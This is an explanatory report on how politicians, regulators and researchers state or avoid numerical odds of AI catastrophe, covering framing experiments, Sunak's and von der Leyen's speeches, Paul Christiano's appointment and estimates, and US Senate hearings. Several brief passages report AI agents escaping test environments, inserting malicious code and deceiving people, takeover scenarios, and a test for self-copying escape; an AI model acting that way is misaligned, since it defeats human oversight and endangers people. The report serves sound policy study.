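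In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers varied the odds to make each plan look promising, middling or poor, and randomly assigned participants to see the odds in words or as percentages. In the middling version of the rescue, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive, while others read 65 percent and 80 percent. Participants then rated their support for the mission, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

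| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | all scenarios | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 208 officials | middling hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| 199 officials at another college | middling hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | all scenarios | −0.45 |
| 1,458 members of the public | middling hostage rescue | −0.98 |

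Numbers made people more cautious, the opposite of what the critics feared. The officials in the smaller group were also almost a point more willing to wait for further information. But officials' support clearly dropped only for the middling hostage rescue. In the larger group, the drone and aid scenarios produced no significant change.

Friedman and colleagues left open why numbers had this effect. Perhaps percentages let people multiply the chances of each step. A plan that is "likely" to find the hostages and then "very likely" to save them sounds promising, but if those chances are 65 and 80 percent, the plan has a 52 percent chance of success.

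In the second experiment, participants made their own probability estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in percentages gave estimates closer to 0 or 100 than people who chose from seven phrases, and their answers were less accurate. The officials' error scores, which measure the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, were 14 percent worse among those who used percentages. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, which was not significant among the better half of participants.

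Expressing odds in words doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials of NATO countries and their partners. Statements the officials rated 90 percent likely were true 58 percent of the time, and they showed similar biases whether they answered in words or numbers. Two minutes of training helped. Converting numbers into words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common phrases, which consistently made them less accurate.

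On this evidence, Schumer did better to ask for numbers than to settle for "a distinct possibility", provided he treated them as guesses from people who were probably overconfident. The evidence doesn't show much more than that, because the rescue scenario described a familiar kind of event, its middling version gave no odds below 35 percent, and officials had one mission to approve or reject. Nobody knows whether a 10 percent chance of extinction, with no date or proposal attached, has a similar effect.

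Even if it does, it could push a senator either way. If the proposed action is building superintelligence, more caution means slowing down. But a senator who thinks of the proposed action as a new law may become warier of the law and want more information first, and the roadmap's many requests for study would suit that senator.

### Whether officials act on the figures

Some people who follow AI policy think that p(doom) matters a great deal to researchers but very little to governments. They argue that the FBI would already have raided the laboratories if officials believed AI companies had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. Schumer's forum fits this view. He heard double-digit odds from at least one guest and told reporters that the panel was calmer than expected. Five months later, he published a plan whose largest figure was for spending on AI innovation.

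However, inaction is weak evidence of disbelief, because Congress is slow to act on many dangers that its members accept are real. The officials in the hostage experiment did respond to numbers, but those numbers described the consequences of a choice in front of them. Asking senators how high the risk would have to be before they voted to license or halt AI developers would show whether p(doom) matters to them, but as far as the public record shows, nobody asked.

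## Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen: extinction warnings without a number, 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned of human extinction from AI in a major speech in September 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did the same in October. Both quoted the same one-sentence statement, and neither gave any odds. Lina Khan gave her 15 percent weeks later.

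### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the sentence on May 30, 2023. The signatories wanted the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them.

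The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability, date, cause or remedy. Its organisers kept it short on purpose. They explain on its page that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted worried experts to know how many others agreed.

People who put the risk at 50 percent could sign the statement, as could people who put it far below 1 percent. A 0.25 percent chance of all eight billion people dying means 20 million expected deaths, which is within the range of estimates for Covid-19. The signatories were comparing how much priority the risks should get rather than how likely they are. The press release blurred this distinction with a headline that put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

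### Von der Leyen's State of the Union address

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023, von der Leyen said AI would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help with climate change. In the Commission's text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she continued, "But we also should not underestimate the very real threats." She said hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts" had recently issued a warning, and she read out its single sentence in full.

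She did not say whether she agreed with it or how likely she thought extinction was. The phrase "very real" doesn't indicate a likelihood, since a threat can be real and improbable. She added only that AI was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated", which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

She then proposed a global framework with three pillars. The first was "guardrails", mainly the AI Act, the EU's draft law on AI. The second was a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations panel that summarises climate science for governments. It would bring together scientists, technology companies and independent experts. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) led its report with this idea. The third was "guiding innovation", which included opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. She also wanted companies to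 follow the AI Act voluntarily before it took effect, and she wanted all these efforts to lead to minimum global standards.

Of the measures von der Leyen described, only the panel had much to do with extinction. The Commission had drafted the AI Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and it was the Parliament that pressed for rules on the large general-purpose models that most worry the statement's signatories. Giving start-ups access to supercomputers does nothing to reduce the risk she had just cited, though it may be good industrial policy.

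### Sunak at the Royal Society

Sunak responded to the statement the week it came out, saying that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them the government was looking at it very carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

Sunak gave his main speech on the subject at the Royal Society in London on October 26, 2023, six days before the summit. He started with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. He then described loss of control as a risk "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" (official text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He linked this to "super intelligence" and quoted the extinction statement in full.

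By linking them with "Indeed", Sunak treated loss of control and extinction as one risk. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he added that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning about them.

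Sunak used this expected-loss argument, made without numbers, to justify new institutions but not new laws. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all", because companies should not be "marking their own homework". The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on the subject. He also proposed an international expert panel, again inspired by the IPCC, to write a report on the state of AI science. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

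The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Sunak had invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not extinction.

### The complaint about present harms

Many researchers and campaigners thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts thought the government was too focused on catastrophic but speculative risks. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that the meeting dwelt on remote existential risks. They also said it shut out the workers and communities that AI affected most, such as people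 who might be sacked or profiled by an algorithm.

Sunak drew more of this criticism than von der Leyen, and probably deserved to. She quoted one warning about extinction, then turned to a law that dealt largely with discrimination, surveillance and other present harms. He organised a summit around the most advanced models and ruled out early legislation, so he offered nothing to workers who objected to automated sacking.

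However, an interest in extinction did not by itself push other harms aside. Sunak included bias and misinformation in the new institute's remit. The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By then ministers were talking mainly about crime and national security, not extinction.

### What people hear in "unlikely"

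Journalists interpreted Sunak's speech very differently. Computer Weekly's summary was that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), left out "unlikely" and presented AI and pandemics as risks of the same size instead of a shared priority. The Center for AI Safety's own press release had also equated the size of the risks. Heale (2023) wrote in The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for the prime minister at certain points in the speech.

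His wording was also ambiguous. In British English "most unlikely" usually means "very unlikely", but after a list of other dangers it could also mean the least likely item on the list, which sets no upper limit on the probability.

Some organisations try to solve this problem by attaching numbers to words. The IPCC does it, and so do British intelligence analysts.

| Phrase | IPCC scale | British intelligence scale |
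|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 0–33% | about 25–35% |
| "very unlikely" (IPCC) or "highly unlikely" (British) | 0–10% | about 10–20% |
| "exceptionally unlikely" (IPCC) or "remote chance" (British) | 0–1% | up to about 5% |

British intelligence assessments use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 25 to 35 percent, but Sunak used the word in a speech, where it does not imply that range. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which alarmed people around the world, would be "highly unlikely" on the intelligence scale, so he and Sunak could have held the same opinion.

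Intelligence agencies adopted such scales after vague wording had caused misunderstandings. Sherman Kent, who ran the office at the CIA that wrote its main forecasts, gave the best-known example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

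A published scale only partly solves the problem. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities the scientists meant in sentences from an IPCC report. Readers tended to give answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Their estimates were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

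Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in experiments published in 2011 that people took the same low-probability phrase to mean a higher chance when the outcome was worse. Both results suggest that an audience told extinction is "unlikely" will assume a higher probability than the speaker had in mind. Neither study covered extinction or AI, though, and a listener who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction may take "unlikely" as a polite way of saying zero.

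### What a leader gains and loses by avoiding a figure

If Sunak had said "5 percent", he would have had to explain where the figure came from, and he could not have done so. His critics would have called it invented, and people who fear AI would have asked why a government that believed it was not stopping the companies. Leaving out a number also let him speak for a wide coalition. Governments that disagreed about the odds could still sign the Bletchley declaration, just as researchers who disagreed had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May.

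Sunak also did not need to state a probability to justify his proposal. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million in safety appraisals. At that rate, extinction would cost about £136 trillion, counting only Britain's roughly 68 million people. A £100 million taskforce is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. "Unlikely" is precise enough for that decision, whether it means 20 percent or 0.1 percent.

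The vagueness becomes a problem when the measures are expensive, as delaying powerful AI by several years would be. Sunak's argument against early legislation also required a rough estimate of the odds, because waiting to understand a technology is sensible if disaster is very unlikely in the meantime but reckless otherwise.

When a leader gives no number, it is hard to tell whether he or she has changed his or her mind. Hinton gives numbers, so readers can compare his statements by year and see that his time frame has shortened. Von der Leyen has become much more willing to talk about slowing AI down since 2023, but it is unclear whether she now thinks extinction is more likely or is following the AI companies' lead.

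### Europe and Britain since 2023

The panel that both leaders asked for now exists, in a form close to Sunak's proposal. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The report said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Unlike the IPCC, it gave these terms no numerical probabilities.

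The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A code of practice for the most advanced models, which the Commission approved in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. Developers are supposed to estimate its probability, but they may use words such as "unlikely" instead of a number.

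Von der Leyen returned to the subject in her address of September 16, 2026. Four days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging rival companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve the capabilities of their best models more slowly. She repeated his phrase and promised to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, noted that she set no date and named no companies, although the Commission already had enforcement powers over their models.

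Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, quote von der Leyen's warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of the dangers of models that improve themselves. She told the European Parliament that chief executives were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She had relied on developers in the same way in 2023.

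Von der Leyen could have cited a new figure, since Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the odds at more than 10 percent days earlier. That same week, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. News reports of her address quote no odds, and neither does the summary in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), where she calls herself "an optimist".

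The reaction was mixed. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir she was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, pointed out that the Commission was praising guardrails while working with industry to loosen its digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme AI risks, welcomed her directness but wanted red lines and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), some members of the European Parliament doubted that the EU could do much, since most leading developers are elsewhere.

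Uuk's question is the most useful one because a regulator that demands proof of control has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that the EU wanted companies to prove compliance with its safety rules in order to operate there. A threshold for that proof would be a probability, even if officials didn't state it as one.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also made her case without odds. She called for global rules that September, the Turkish newspaper Sabah reported in *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026). By early October the EU had backed a plan from Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that Virkkunen supported her argument with that summer's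 incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Incidents are more useful than a p(doom) in a political argument because opponents can look them up, but they don't show how likely extinction is.

By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign's text cites the 2023 extinction warning but gives no odds. No British or European minister seems to have offered a personal figure since 2023. This is less certain for ordinary members of parliament, who may have quoted Hinton in a debate, but none has become known for a number as Khan did.

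## Paul Christiano's odds and his appointment to the US AI Safety Institute, 2024

Paul Christiano published his odds of AI catastrophe in the spring of 2023, a year before the US government hired him to test AI models, so anyone who objected to his appointment could already look them up. Lina Khan gave her 15 percent estimate while she was in office.

Christiano is a computer scientist who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project there to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. That project became METR.

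### A testing body without regulatory powers

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute tested models and wrote guidance. It could not license developers, fine them or stop a release, so it depended on their cooperation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help it, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not.

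Christiano became head of AI safety, working under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* that he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and contribute to guidance on testing and reducing risks. He could influence what the government tested for but had no power to make companies act on the results.

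### Several numbers from one person

On the technology podcast Bankless in April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 percent. He also gave "more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) quoted both figures. Christiano expected the danger to come after people had deployed AI almost everywhere, not from a single machine attacking without warning.

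Some people misinterpreted these figures, so Christiano wrote out a fuller set that spring.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, in total | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that people build | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, in total | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
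| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, whether or not they kill anyone, and "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. None of the estimates has a calendar date.

The categories overlap, so adding up the table would count some futures twice. Christiano estimated that most people die in about half of AI takeovers, which is about 11 percent of all futures. Takeover (22 percent) and mass death from other causes (9 percent) add up to 31 percent. The remaining 15 points of the 46 percent cover other ways to ruin the future, such as a permanent dystopia. The two podcast figures are consistent with these estimates, since 11 percent is within the 10 to 20 percent range and 46 percent is close to even odds.

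Christiano did not recommend deferring to any of his estimates, even the 15 percent, which was the only one that had much to do with his work. He said the numbers had 0.5 significant figures and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next.

When a reader asked, Christiano also put the chance of takeover by AI systems that people build at about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with 15 percent with realistic efforts. This is close to the pair of probabilities that Stuart Russell called for in his objection at Schumer's forum. The 35-point gap is Christiano's guess at how much prevention can achieve, but it does not measure the effect of any law, because "effort" included what companies would do for their own reasons. Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

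Fortune's headline gave the 10 to 20 percent figure and specified that many or most people would be dead, which was fair. By the time of the appointment, journalists preferred the 50 percent figure, and none used the 15 percent. In March 2024, an opinion article in the Daily Beast described Christiano as predicting a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity". He had not said this, and his even odds included many futures in which most people survive. He put the chance that most humans die at 20 percent, or 11 percent if only takeovers count.

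### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. The appointment reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and one source said officials had rushed it through without telling anyone.

Staff reportedly objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism, not to his odds. They feared that the ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe. Longtermism, an offshoot, gives priority to humanity's distant future. Both had a poor reputation in Washington by then, partly because the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had been a prominent supporter.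 Critics also accused the movement, as others had accused Sunak, of neglecting present harms.

The evidence for a staff revolt at NIST was thin. VentureBeat attributed the story to at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It did not say how many people had threatened to leave, name any dissenting employee, or quote a letter or petition. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded when the article came out. No one appears to have resigned publicly over the appointment. Some NIST staff may well have been unhappy, but writers who present a mass revolt as established fact go beyond the reporting.

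Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was the only named person VentureBeat quoted on the dispute. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks that President Biden's executive order had given the institute, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood the scientists' worry, because NIST was known for careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

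Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on April 16, when the department named Christiano and four others to the institute's leadership. She called them "the best in their fields". The department's announcement described his research, degrees and experience testing models but did not mention his odds or the controversy. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) had "an AI 'doomer'" in the headline, opened with his 50 percent estimate and gave his 10 to 20 percent estimate further down.

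Christiano was less pessimistic than the word "doomer" suggests. He was well known among specialists for opposing the view that catastrophe is close to certain, and Semafor later described him as a longtime believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

The Daily Beast article also criticized people other than Christiano. It listed his odds, Khan's 15 percent and Schumer's question to the forum as signs that a movement was gaining influence over the Biden administration. A politician considering giving a figure has reason to notice this, because the article treated Khan's guess at the end of a podcast as evidence of an allegiance she had never expressed.

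### Whether stated odds should disqualify a tester

A tester who expects disaster may look harder for danger and read ambiguous results as alarming. Even testers who reason correctly from the same result can disagree if they start with different odds. Suppose one tester thinks a model is 50 percent likely to be dangerous and another thinks 5 percent, and they get a test result that is five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The first should move to about 83 percent and the second to about 21. The first would probably advise against release, and the second might not.

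Christiano's odds affect a judgment of how dangerous a model is much more than a measurement of what it can do, and the institute mostly supplied measurements. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart published tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The two institutes compared the model with others on tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and gave no odds of catastrophe. Other laboratories could run similar tests and object if the results looked wrong.

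Bias could more easily affect the choice of what to test. The institute was due to receive up to $10 million, and money spent on measuring whether a model could help build a weapon could not be spent on measuring discrimination. The critics had a serious point here, but much of their complaint applied to the White House, whose order had set the priorities that Kaushik cited.

Excluding people who had stated odds would still have left testers with strong opinions, whether they thought the risk was one in a million or had never given a number. Because Christiano had published his reasoning, a sceptical colleague could ask whether a given test reflected it. The exclusion would also have removed much of the relevant expertise, since few people in 2024 had experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, and many of them had taken up the work because they were worried about the risk.

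In a related situation in 1979, a federal appeals court allowed Michael Pertschuk, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to take part in writing rules on television advertising to children, although he had publicly attacked such advertising. The judges held that an official must step aside only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". Christiano wrote no binding rules, and his statement that his estimate may double from one day to the next suggests that his mind was not closed.

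Openness is only a partial defence, though. Christiano seems to have written much less in public after he joined the government, so outsiders had only his 2023 figures while he was testing models. It would have been better if he had updated them every year.

Christiano's links to OpenAI, a company he might have to test, were a better reason for concern than his odds of AI catastrophe. In September 2026 he confirmed that when he left OpenAI he had signed its standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, though he disputed a critic's account of its legal effect. He said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST. The articles that attacked his appointment in 2024 were about his beliefs and his associates.

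### The institute under a new name

The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and within weeks Fortune reported that planned layoffs of new employees might end the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. Christiano stayed on as a senior technical adviser.

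In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that Burns was replaced because the White House discovered he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned after three months. By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

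On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said he would remain a government adviser but recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. His odds of AI catastrophe had not kept him from evaluating models under either president.

### Christiano's figures in 2026

On the day he joined the board, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He feared that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve themselves faster than anyone could make them safe. He gave his odds in a footnote and gave other odds in November.

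| Setting, 2026 | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, September 9 | 4% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year |
| Written statement, September 9 | 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | three years |
| Hinton Lecture in Toronto, November 10 | "maybe 20 percent" | people "dead or enslaved", or suffering collateral damage | one year |
| Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, November 16 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | one year |

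Christiano gave 15 percent both in 2023 and in the footnote, but for different periods. The 2023 figure covered the whole time until AI made human thinking obsolete, however long that took, and the new one covers three years. If he meant roughly the same event both times, he had become much more worried.

It is less clear that his odds rose again between September and November. As a ratio, 4 percent is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, so a person who still believed 4 percent could say that the risk was "more like" 10 than 1. Constantin (2026) treated the remark as a point estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In the same interview, he said that the risk would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The "maybe 20 percent" from Toronto covers a wider range of harms, including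 collateral damage short of a takeover.

Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely reason most of them would die. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so his claim implies lifetime odds of roughly 25 percent or more, higher than the 20 percent he gave in 2023 for most humans dying soon after powerful AI arrives.

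The "doomer" label also returned. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reproduced an American report of the appointment, and this time the new board member's near-term odds were alarming. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, but headline writers identified him as an OpenAI board member.

Critics in 2024 said that Christiano's fears made him unfit for the job. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, complained instead that sitting on the board of an AI company undermined his warnings, and asked why people who believed such things weren't "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano had already said in his September statement that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because he believed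 OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

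## Catastrophe odds in congressional hearings, 2023 to 2026

Some congressional committees, including the Senate Judiciary Committee, have witnesses testify under oath, and committees publish transcripts of their hearings. A senator who wanted an AI executive's p(doom) on the public record could have asked for it at a hearing. Chuck Schumer's forum was closed, so nobody can check who said what there. Paul Christiano gave his latest odds in a footnote, a lecture and a podcast, where he could choose how much to say.

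Senators brought up the end of humanity at two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on May 16 and July 25, 2023. No senator at either hearing gave odds of it or quoted anyone else's.

### Blumenthal reads Altman's words back to him

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses in May were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry.

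A member who quotes an expert's warning can raise an alarming idea with the expert's authority behind it, without having to defend it as a personal view. If the expert is the witness, he or she has to confirm the words or back away from them on the record.

Blumenthal accurately quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The sentence is easy to misread because "probably" applies to the ranking. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and from everything else lower still, could have written the same thing. Altman was plainly writing about extinction, since he went on to say that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

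The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows what became of the sentence.

| Speaker | Words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Reads out Altman's sentence | Raises extinction in Altman's name |
| Blumenthal | "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he calls his own biggest nightmare | Offers Altman a milder meaning |
| Blumenthal | Asks for Altman's biggest nightmare and whether he shares the concern about jobs | Lets Altman choose which question to answer |
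| Altman | Expects a significant impact on jobs but is optimistic; calls GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" | Answers only about jobs |
| Montgomery | Talks about jobs and training | Extinction drops out of the discussion |
| Marcus | Doubts that Altman's worst fear is employment, and says Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" | Reopens the question |
| Blumenthal | Asks if Altman cares to respond | Leaves it up to Altman |
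| Altman | Fears that the industry will "cause significant harm to the world"; if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" | Neither repeats nor withdraws the 2015 sentence |
| Blumenthal | Thanks Altman and praises OpenAI and IBM for coming | Moves on |

Quoting Altman let Blumenthal draw on his authority without saying whether he agreed, but Blumenthal was much less successful at putting Altman on the record. Altman's phrase "significant harm to the world" could mean mass unemployment, rigged elections or extinction, and he said even that only because Marcus, a fellow witness, objected. Asking "Do you still believe this?" would have left Altman far less room for ambiguity.

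Blumenthal most likely came to talk about jobs, since he had called the loss of huge numbers of them "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement, before Altman spoke. Or he may have found extinction too outlandish to discuss, or been helping a cooperative witness.

Reporters preferred the vaguer phrase. CBS News used "go quite wrong" in the headline of *Father of ChatGPT*. The Hill quoted Altman's "worst fears" and reported that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions on subjects from intellectual property to jobs.

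A member of Congress can go from quoting a warning to endorsing it by adding a few words. In 2025, a question on a play-money prediction market asked whether any elected federal official would endorse the phrase "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", and its rules defined the difference. The phrase is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Under the rules, an official who said that experts were warning of this would not count. One who added "frankly I can see how they might be right" would, because that implied a p(doom) above 5 percent. The rules are one person's attempt at a definition, but they fit Blumenthal's position well, since he had quoted an expert without adding that the expert might be right.

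### Kennedy's hypothesis and Hawley's list

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought up extinction at the same hearing without quoting anyone. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it and damage it, and that there is "likely a berserk wing" of the AI community that could use the technology "to kill all of us", intentionally or not. Kennedy used "likely" to describe whether such people exist, not whether they would succeed. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English.

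Montgomery suggested that companies disclose what data they use to train their models, and that there be rules for the riskiest uses. Kennedy kept interrupting her to ask for specifics. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. He also wanted money for safety research and an agency that could recall products. Kennedy replied that he was not sure he agreed with the review, "but that's a good one."

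Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests aimed at Kennedy's third assumption. His most concrete statement about catastrophe that morning was that one test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Kennedy's approach has an advantage over asking for a p(doom). Witnesses who disagree completely about the odds can still say what they would do if the danger were real, and a legislator needs to know that anyway. However, their answers do not show how much money a reform would be worth. A licensing agency that is worth funding if the odds of catastrophe are 10 percent might be a waste of money if they are one in ten million.

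Later in the hearing, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of the risks of AI "even in its current form", including lost jobs, loss of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and went on without waiting for an answer. The list did not include extinction, but he had limited it to present systems.

Hawley said an open letter from about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed by then and that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hawley did not mention the letter's question about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and said that what mattered was the tests a model had to pass. Montgomery doubted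 that a pause was practical.

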